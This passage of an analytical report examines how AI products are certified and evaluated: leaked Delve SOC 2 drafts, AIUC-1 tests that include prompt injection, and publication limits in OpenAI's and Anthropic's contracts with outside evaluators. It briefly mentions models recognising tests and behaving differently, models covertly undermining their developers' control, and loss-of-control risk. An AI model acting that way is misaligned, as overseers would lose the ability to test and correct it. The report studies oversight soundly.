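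The shared sentence also comes from the description of the vendor's system, which the vendor is supposed to write. Compliance software may reasonably suggest wording for that part, and Deepdelver accepts that other companies help with it. Repetition in the auditor's test results is much harder to explain. All 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 99 per cent chance of keeping all its customers for those months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7 per cent. At 95 per cent, it would be less than one in 500,000. Every draft also stated that the company had reported no security incidents and made no significant changes to its key staff.

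A few of the files seem to be trial runs, with company names such as "sdf", so there were fewer than 494 real customers. This hardly weakens the argument, because if the statement about departing customers was false for even some companies, whoever wrote it had not checked.

#### Delve's defence

Delve's chief executive called the December email "AI-generated" and said its claims were falsified. Deepdelver reports that Delve also told a customer that the draft was just a starting point and that every company in the business worked this way. In March Delve also denied the post's accusations, according to a Business Insider article that ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reposted.

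The "starting point" defence would hold if the auditors had done their own tests and then corrected the drafts. A template that already contains "no exceptions noted" is poor practice, but an honest auditor could replace the words after finding an exception. Deepdelver compared the drafts for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, with their published reports and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. Deepdelver asserts the same of every other company in the spreadsheet, but two examples can't establish that. Records of the auditors' tests would show whether the defence holds for any given report.

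Deepdelver is not a neutral witness, having had a grievance against Delve, and admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate. But that admission is more believable because it damages Deepdelver, and the case against the reports depends mainly on the leaked files. The claims about what Delve's managers knew need other evidence. Captain Compliance reports another unproven allegation, that a Delve employee later gave Deepdelver a recording in which Kaushik questioned whether an audit partner had reviewed any evidence and seemed comfortable with the arrangement.

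One leaked report concerned a subsidiary of a listed company, which had written its own detailed description and stated that the examination covered all five SOC 2 subjects. But according to Deepdelver, the report contained tests for security only. A customer could have noticed the discrepancy by comparing two sections of the report, but not by looking at a badge.

#### What happened next

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory in early April 2026. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, confirmed that the two had "parted ways". The AICPA has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and will act against any members who broke professional standards. Neither step is a finding that Delve did what Deepdelver alleges.

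Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI models. In March, hackers used stolen login details to put malicious code into LiteLLM, widely used software from Berrie AI, whose compliance Delve had handled. Through LiteLLM, the hackers reached Mercor and took personal data on more than 40,000 contractors. Contractors filed five federal lawsuits against Mercor in the first week of April. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, one of them, *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, case 6:26-CV-00143-H, also names Berrie AI and Delve.

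The suit was at its opening stage in April 2026, and a complaint alone isn't proof. It also cites the whistleblower, so it doesn't independently confirm the post. To win against Delve, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that a proper examination would have made the theft less likely, which is difficult when the attackers had valid login details.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if Delve's reports are flawed, the customers that relied on them may be liable. A company that told its clients it had tested its backups can't easily defend itself by saying that its compliance software wrote the claim.

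### Why routine oversight missed it

American accounting firms that carry out SOC 2 examinations must undergo peer review, in which another accountant checks a sample of their work. A full cycle lasts three years, according to an AICPA report on the programme. Pearlman writes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A new firm that signs ten reports a week could therefore sign about 780 before its first review is due, while truthfully telling customers that it is enrolled.

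Copied reports are hard for a peer reviewer to spot one at a time. A report may describe sensible controls and tests, and look suspicious only next to another company's report with the same sentences. In May 2026, the AICPA issued guidance acknowledging that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timetables, may now select about five files and compare them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 work early in the process.

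Comparing a random sample of a firm's reports should work well against wholesale copying. If the firm copied 40 per cent of its reports from one template, a sample of five would contain at least two copies about 66 per cent of the time. If it copied only 20 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent. Comparing the text of every report by computer would catch both cases with little effort, though someone would need the authority to collect the reports.

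Peer review also covers only some of the parties involved in producing a report. The software company is usually not an accounting firm, so nobody peer-reviews it, and a person who signs reports without a licence may never enrol in peer review. Probo's *An Open Letter to AICPA and ISO Accreditation Bodies* (2026) appealed to two sets of supervisors because companies like Delve sell security certificates under ISO standards as well as SOC 2 reports.

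Buyers had some of the evidence. Deepdelver's company lost several sales when customers questioned its security claims. It could not have produced the penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that its documents described. Other customers never opened the report. Those who asked questions each saw only one vendor's report. SOC 2 reports are not meant to be published, only shared with readers who know the system, so until the leak hardly anyone outside Delve and its auditors could have compared hundreds of them.

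O'Brien had described the general pattern in the profession's own journal weeks before Deepdelver's post. But O'Brien did not name any companies, so the complaint gave buyers no reason to doubt any particular report.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, requires someone to test how the AI behaves, which SOC 2 does not. Limebear explains the scheme in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. These break down into 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, depending on what the agent does.

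Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC and the vendor first agree which agent is in scope, and the vendor fixes any gaps they find in its safeguards. AIUC then runs thousands of simulated attacks and difficult situations against the working product. Some tests use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker. Others check whether the agent invents facts, leaks private data or uses its tools without permission. Finally, an auditor reviews all the evidence. A vendor that passes gets a detailed report, a certificate valid for 12 months and a badge for its advertising. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

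AIUC-1's quarterly testing is an advantage because AI products change so often. A SOC 2 report on last year's controls would not reveal that an agent began leaking data after an update in March, but a retest in April might. The security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers have to ask for the latest retest. They should also ask what happens to the badge if the agent fails a retest.

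AIUC-1 shares some of SOC 2's weaknesses. The vendor chooses its auditor, and it has wide discretion over what to submit because the standard doesn't define "agent". Zeltser also warns that a vendor can use documents alone to satisfy some controls in the safety and society sections, which call for more judgement. The society section covers catastrophic misuse, where a written policy is poor evidence of what an agent will do.

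### ElevenLabs and its 5,835 tests

ElevenLabs announced that its agents had undergone "5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". The number mostly describes how much testing was done and doesn't show how well the agents performed. ElevenLabs itself says that every system assessed under AIUC-1 goes through more than 5,000 simulations.

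| In the announcement | What a buyer would still need to know |
|---|---|
| 5,835 tests | How many the agents failed, at the first attempt and after any fixes |
| 14 risk categories | The number of tests and failures in each |
| "Robustness" | The pass mark, and the worst thing an agent did |
| ElevenLabs Agents | Which agents, with which models, instructions and tools |
| Insurance | Who can claim, up to what amount, and which losses the policy excludes |

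Suppose, for illustration, that the agents failed 1 per cent of the tests, or 58. If the tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each had about 417. Failures scattered across all the categories would be unremarkable, but if all 58 were in one category, the agents failed 14 per cent of the tests for that risk. Severity matters as much, because reading a stranger's bank details aloud even once may be unacceptable, while wandering off the subject 58 times is a nuisance. Many of the tests may also be slight variations of the same attack, which would make the 5,835 tests weaker evidence than the same number of distinct ones.

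Most of these figures probably exist. Limebear writes that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each risk category and a report with a full breakdown of the results. ElevenLabs may share these results with serious customers. It has a good reason not to publish the wording of attacks that worked, but the number of failures in each category would help attackers much less.

The certificate also doesn't cover the agents that other companies build on ElevenLabs's platform, more than three million so far, though a quick reader might assume it does. ElevenLabs says that an agent built there is "up to 75%" of the way to certification, so the customer still has to earn its own certificate. One customer, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it, did so in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. That speed doesn't prove the examination was weak, because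 the platform may already include most of the safeguards. But a buyer who remembers the SOC 2 reports will want to see what the tests found.

ElevenLabs also helps AIUC write the requirements for voice agents. Its engineers' advice is valuable because they know how such products fail, but they may also propose, without bad intent, requirements that their own product already meets. Publishing each contributor's proposals would let outsiders judge whether this has happened.

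### Whether insurance keeps the certifier strict

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser says it also issues the certificates, while Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue one. Both may be true if AIUC issues the certificates that the auditor approves. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that there is a conflict of interest at every step. An auditor that displeases AIUC could lose its accreditation, and AIUC earns more by certifying more vendors. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before 2008.

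AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if it certifies a bad agent and then has to pay for the damage. Neither TRUSTe nor a rating agency had that reason to be careful. The argument is strong in principle, but it depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC charges $40,000 to certify an agent and $60,000 to insure it for a year, and that a poor agent causes $200,000 in claims on average. If AIUC pays every claim itself, it will lose an average of $100,000 by passing the poor agent, so it should refuse. But if other insurers take 90 per cent of the premiums and pay 90 per cent of the claims, AIUC receives $46,000 and pays out an average of $20,000, so it earns $26,000 by passing an agent it ought to fail. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has said that "leading insurers" offer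 cover to certified companies, which suggests that others carry at least part of the risk. Those insurers would have a strong incentive to check AIUC's work, but they may need several years of claims to judge it.

An insurer can also protect itself without being strict, by raising the price, capping the payout or excluding the most dangerous uses, none of which changes the agent. It also has no financial reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim. A customer will complain if an agent invents a refund policy, and somebody will pay, but people with strong accents may never know that the agent gives them slightly worse service. In a catastrophe, the losses could far exceed the limit of any policy, so the insurer would pay for only a small part of the harm.

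#### Which claims would test the argument

The obvious way to test the certificate is to compare insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents. AIUC probably can't do this with its own customers, because a vendor needs the certificate to get the insurance. Another insurer that covers both kinds could, but the comparison could mislead, because careful companies may be the most eager to seek certification and would have fewer accidents even if the certificate were worthless.

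A comparison among certified agents would be more informative. If the tests measure real risk, agents that only just passed should later cause more losses than agents that passed easily. Suppose 5 per cent of the agents that only just passed and 3 per cent of those that passed easily lead to an insurance claim in a given year. AIUC would need about 1,500 agents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because the scheme is young, certifying that many may take a while, and it would need even more if agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

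AIUC could publish some useful figures much sooner:

- the share of losses it pays itself
- the number of applicants it turns away and certificates it withdraws
- claims made, paid and refused in each risk category, with the number of agents insured
- the test results of agents that later led to a claim

A low number of insurance claims would not be enough alone to support AIUC's reply to Korman, because a policy with many exclusions also produces few claims. The reply would have better support if AIUC withdrew certificates after bad retests and agents with poor scores went on to cause more losses. Until then, insurance gives some reason to expect AIUC to be somewhat strict, especially about common and expensive mistakes.

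### What ISO/IEC 42001 does differently

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids much of this concentration of roles. The international committees that write it do not sell insurance for AI agents, and independent certification bodies do the audits. The vendor still pays its certifier, but the certifier answers to an accreditation body that neither wrote the criteria nor profits from the vendor's sales. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

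The drawback is that the certificate doesn't cover how a model behaves. An auditor checks whether a company has policies for AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. Sorrel's maker could record the risk of missed messages, discuss it at the proper meeting, decide that 8 per cent is acceptable and keep its certificate. The certificate is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the company will deal with faults in an orderly way, but a sales page that said "ISO-certified safe AI" would be misleading.

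Separate roles don't guarantee a careful audit either. According to IANS, the accusations against Delve include fabricated evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard that also has an accreditation system. Buyers should therefore check that the certificate is still valid and that an accredited body issued it.

Zeltser advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1, which covers the agent, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the organisation around it. This advice suits a large customer that can read both sets of documents. A small clinic with time for only one request would learn more by asking the vendor for the agent's failures in each risk category at its latest quarterly retest.

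## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

If a vendor refuses to give a clinic those figures, the clinic could ask the evaluator that ran the tests, but the evaluator has often signed a contract that stops it from answering. At the largest AI companies, such contracts determine much of what the public learns about new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. The developers ran 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators kept recurring, and some had funding from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

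### How accurate reports can give a false picture

Suppose an honest evaluator writes reports on 100 AI models, and 30 of the reports describe a serious fault. If the developers let it publish all 70 favourable reports but only 10 of the critical ones, 12.5% of the published reports will describe a serious fault, compared with 30% of all the reports, even though every published sentence is accurate.

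Developers can get the same effect earlier by choosing who tests a model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A refusal leaves the public with results only from the evaluators the company allowed to test the model, though it is not evidence of how safe the model is.

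Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before the public can use it, and it may recognise a test and behave differently. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, which testing the model alone does not reveal. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, was preparing to test models earlier itself and so had an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound for any risk that arises during development.

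Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. The companies deserve credit for doing so, but outsiders can't tell how many other incidents there were.

### The clauses OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI may then show them unreleased models and internal information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviews and approves the assessors' publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy".

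The clauses themselves give OpenAI more power than that. Assessors may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The approval clause does not limit OpenAI to objecting over secrets or errors. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and include no way to appeal.

"Confidential information" covers a great deal:

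- the outputs of unreleased models, and anything the assessor discovers by using them
- the assessor's own work product
- the terms of the contract

A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the assessor wants to publish. OpenAI sets the release date, so it influences when findings can appear. If OpenAI shelved a model because an assessor had found it dangerous, that finding would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to its release. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is looser: confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and non-commercial research on versions that are already public is exempt.

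An assessor bound by the last item on the list could not tell readers what restrictions it had accepted, so they could not know how to interpret its report. OpenAI partly fixed this by publishing the clauses.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. An assessor that reports bad results therefore gets the same fee, though it may still worry about its next contract. Some assessors decline the money. METR, a non-profit evaluator, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies have given it model access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model), and an evaluator can lose that access even if it takes no fee.

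Requiring approval has not stopped publication altogether. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after it reviewed them. Readers can't tell from the list how often OpenAI refused approval or what it asked assessors to change.

#### Secrets, errors and vetoes

Companies use the word "review" for three different powers. Sorrel's maker, for instance, might have any of these over the laboratory's report:

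| Power | What the maker could do | Who has the last word | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review for secrets | Remove the details of how Sorrel's software works | The maker, within an agreed definition of a secret | The maker labels embarrassing evidence a secret |
| Review for accuracy | Point out that the laboratory named the wrong version | The laboratory | The maker presents a disagreement as an error and delays the report |
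| Veto | Forbid the laboratory to reveal that Sorrel missed 16 messages | The maker, for any reason | Readers never learn that the report exists |

There are good reasons to let a company withhold sensitive details and correct errors before an evaluator publishes. A report that taught people how to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot could do more harm than the fault it exposed, and a company's engineers can often spot a tester's mistake in minutes. But a clause that requires the company's written approval also lets it veto publication. OpenAI may have used its clause only to protect secrets and correct errors, but the published wording would also allow a veto.

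### The Reuters investigation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays Reuters' reporting that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

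The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. This fear is reasonable, since people who spend months inside an AI company will learn things that its rivals would pay for. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and there are too few experienced evaluators for each company to have its own. Any ban on working at two companies evidently did not cover whole organisations, because METR agreed to work with OpenAI in November while it was also working at Anthropic.

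A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, described a problem that such measures can't solve. Evaluators can need information to judge the risk that a company regards as crucial intellectual property, and the two sides then argue over redactions (passages that the company removes before publication). For example, if a developer finds a way to train models twice as fast, its rivals would like to know how, but so would anyone trying to work out how soon a more dangerous model will arrive. Other experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or legislation, evaluators would be at the companies' mercy, since the companies also choose who evaluates them.

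Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but firms new to the work need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. According to Stan, it said it normally cuts only confidential details and lets evaluators say so if the cuts are extensive.

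The companies' replies are the strongest evidence in the story because they were given openly. Anthropic in effect admits that it can hold back a new evaluator's report. New evaluators do make mistakes, but they are also the least able to risk a dispute with the company, and Stan's account of the reply doesn't say when this restriction ends. In its reply, OpenAI clearly backs away from its 2025 contracts, which required its approval for any publication.

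### Terms for embedded evaluators

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could see the material and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic also said evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, it said.

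Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions of METR's six-person team, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require the team to remove certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. The team has what Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

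| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Public or nearly finished models by default, more if OpenAI agrees | Anything, by withholding approval | Nothing without permission |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Internal tools and non-public data | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed material, and whether the findings depended on it |
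| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

The newer terms are much better for readers because METR and Apollo Research can now tell them if anything is missing. Under the 2025 clauses, readers might not have known that anything had been left out.

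Apollo Research also agreed not to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it will also keep out a worried engineer's true remark if there are no documents to support it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing without good reason.

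Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

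OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess four specific claims, including that training did not encourage its models to undermine the company's control. This claim is falsifiable, so the assessment could produce bad news for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the deal, recommended building assessments around claims that evaluators can verify or falsify. It also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions, three problems that publication rights do not address.

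### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR has already published several assessments of Anthropic under terms like these, including criticism that no company would choose for its advertising. In October, it found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. It also wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

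Two more documents followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two versions side by side. In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Its private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well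 have been true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could point this out only because it had access to the private version.

In the other November document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

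#### What a reader can infer

A reader can be fairly sure that METR reached these conclusions itself and that Anthropic did not suppress them. Readers also learn from the redaction statement that the published evidence is incomplete in ways that matter. This disclosure is valuable because the same kind of statement can also be reassuring. Earlier in the year, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

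A reader of the November assessment can't check whether "about twice" follows from the evidence. The reader also can't fairly assume that the hidden evidence is worse for Anthropic than the published part, since a breakthrough in efficiency and an alarming loss of control would look the same once redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent evaluator might have estimated 1.6 or 2.5 times from the same documents.

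Comparisons with financial auditing can mislead. An accountant's signature is informative even to people who haven't seen the invoices, because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on loss of control of AI has no such settled methods, and that nobody can develop them if experts share their judgements but not the evidence. An audit at a high assurance level would have the same drawback, because it would give the auditor, but not the public, access to more evidence.

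Letting an evaluator publish a criticism is better evidence of tolerance when the criticism could hurt the company. The finding that Anthropic's research is accelerating worries people concerned about safety, but it might please investors, and Reuters noted that both companies could soon sell shares to the public. Allowing METR to publish it is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. The October verdict on Anthropic's risk report is much stronger evidence.

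Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is sound if the committee can keep the material confidential and has someone who can interpret the evidence.

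### Are evaluators doing the companies' public relations?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) think better contracts would not address the main problem, which is that outside evaluations mostly help the companies' public relations. Evaluators depend on the companies for access and proudly list them as partners, and many of their staff used to work for them. One critic reports hearing from insiders that they would lose access if they publicly criticized a company. When evaluators keep quiet about the danger of human extinction, politicians may conclude that nothing is urgent.

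The critics also argue that companies should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Under the present system, companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, and even then no law forces them to stop. They also say that evaluations take money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

The industry's own language partly supports the critics. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a paper from an association of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm" evaluations or build confidence in safety claims. It also mentions methodological independence, but a company that sets out to confirm its claims will prefer evaluators likely to confirm them.

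Defenders reply that regulation exists, for instance in the European Union and California, and that evaluators helped bring some of it about. Lawmakers also find it easier to require testing when competent testers and methods are already available. The shared backgrounds arise because few people understand these systems, and most who do learned their trade at the companies. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason.

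Evaluators who criticize a company don't always lose their access to it. In October METR published a report on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the following month OpenAI signed METR up for more work. But METR is well known, and dropping it would have drawn press coverage. A small firm hoping for its first contract has less protection.

#### The Belfer Center's count

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) offers a rough test of both positions. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of them as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard, then looked for responses to those 211.

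| What the researchers looked for | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, proportionate public response by the company, among findings of significant risk | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Any documented use in policy, among trackable findings | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Binding government action, among trackable findings | 1 of 211 | 0.5% |

The critics can fairly cite the last row, since until August 2026 hardly any outside finding had led a government to compel anything. The second row slightly supports the defenders because about one adverse finding in five reached policymakers.

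The first row is harder to interpret. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the fault would count as having done nothing. If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57 per cent. The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the findings, because the public has no way to tell which problems were quietly fixed.

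Companies could easily provide that information. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models, it took only a few pages to list which recommendations it had adopted and explain why it had rejected the others. A company that did the same for every serious finding would have a good answer to its critics.

The 211 adverse findings also count against the idea that evaluators only do public relations. But many of the reports came from academics and government institutes, which may not have needed a company's permission, and a count of published reports can't include any that a company blocked. A better test would compare evaluations done under contract with those done without one. METR already labels its assessments this way. For example, it marks its work on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". If contracts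 keep evaluators from publishing criticism, the contracted reports should contain fewer serious criticisms of comparable models.

### Deadlines, marked cuts, dissent and an arbiter

A deadline is the simplest improvement. The contract could give the company 30 days to request cuts, after which the evaluator may publish. This would stop a company from burying a report by never answering, and the findings would come out while people are still deciding whether to buy the model. The company would need extra time when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before engineers fix it. A deadline wouldn't prevent excessive cuts and may encourage them, since a hurried lawyer will remove anything doubtful.

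Publicly marked redactions deal with that problem better. Each redaction should be labeled with the reason for it, such as "security" or "commercial secret", and the conclusion that depends on the missing material. METR's November table comes close to this. The labels reveal very little to competitors and let readers discount a conclusion that depends mostly on hidden evidence. But a company can call almost anything a commercial secret, and readers can't dispute that claim about a passage nobody outside the company has seen.

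An evaluator should also have a guaranteed right to report disagreement with the company's conclusions and with its cuts. METR disagreed with a company's conclusions when it wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold. An evaluator who disagreed with a cut could write, "We think the company removed this passage because it was embarrassing." That would reveal no secrets and might make the company more hesitant to request such a cut, but readers would have only each side's word for why the passage was removed.

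Only an outside arbiter could settle such a dispute. The arbiter would read the full report in confidence and rule on whether each contested cut protected a real secret. It could also check a sample of the uncontested cuts. If a company made 200 cuts and 40 were unjustified, a random sample of ten would include at least one unjustified cut about 90 per cent of the time. The arbiter would need technical knowledge, secure premises and an income that does not depend on the company, all of which cost money, and one more person would know the secrets. A parliamentary committee like Byrne's is independent but probably lacks the expertise, so the body running a common assessment fund might be a better place to find an arbiter.

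Companies could easily write the first three remedies into their next contracts without waiting for anyone. Those remedies would have been enough for most of METR's work, but not for the November assessment. METR marked the cuts in that assessment and explained their importance, and readers still could not check the main result. In cases like that, someone other than the company and its evaluator needs to see the evidence.

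## Rules for advertising benchmark results

The body that owns a test can restrict what a company says about its result, just as a company that commissions an evaluation can often restrict what the evaluator publishes. If the Clinic Inbox Test had a strict owner, Sorrel's maker would have to print "missed 16 of 200 urgent messages" beside the badge or stop using the test's name.

A test owner can enforce such a rule in three ways. If it has trademarked the test's name, it can object to anyone who uses the name misleadingly, including companies it has never dealt with. It can fine or expel its own members, who accepted its rules when they joined. It can also remove a result from its official list, so that customers will not find it there. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which runs benchmarks for database systems, uses all three methods and adopted most of its rules after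 problems arose.

### From TP1 to the TPC

In the mid-1980s, computer makers competed to sell systems that processed bank withdrawals and similar transactions as they happened. Many advertised their scores on TP1, a test that IBM had developed for its own use. According to Shanley, TP1 left out the network and the pauses while customers typed, so a computer could handle far more transactions in the test than in a bank. The test was also poorly defined, and nobody supervised it.

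The database researcher Jim Gray published a better test, DebitCredit, in April 1985. To pass, a system had to complete 95 per cent of transactions within a second, and vendors had to publish the cost of the whole system. DeWitt and Levine, in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, explain another of Gray's rules, which required the test database to hold 100,000 customer accounts for every transaction per second the vendor claimed. Without this rule, a vendor could have shrunk the database to fit in the computer's fast memory and advertised the higher score.

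The DebitCredit benchmark was well designed, but nobody could make vendors follow it. They often dropped key requirements and still called the result a DebitCredit score, and according to Shanley, the advertising got worse. On 10 August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to found the TPC.

### How the TPC repaired its rules

The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in November 1989. Vendors that used it had to publish their test data in a full disclosure report. This dealt with the dropped requirements, because a rival's engineers could see from the report which ones were missing.

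The rivals soon had complaints, but the TPC had no procedure for handling them. During 1990 and 1991 it assigned its technical advisory board to investigate them. The board makes a recommendation and the full council votes. If the council finds a serious breach, it removes the result from the official list.

By the spring of 1991 the results were fairly reliable, but the TPC had no control over how companies advertised them, and benchmarketing became the main problem. In June 1991 the council adopted a fair-use policy under which it expects advertisers to be accurate, include what readers need to know and take care with the results.

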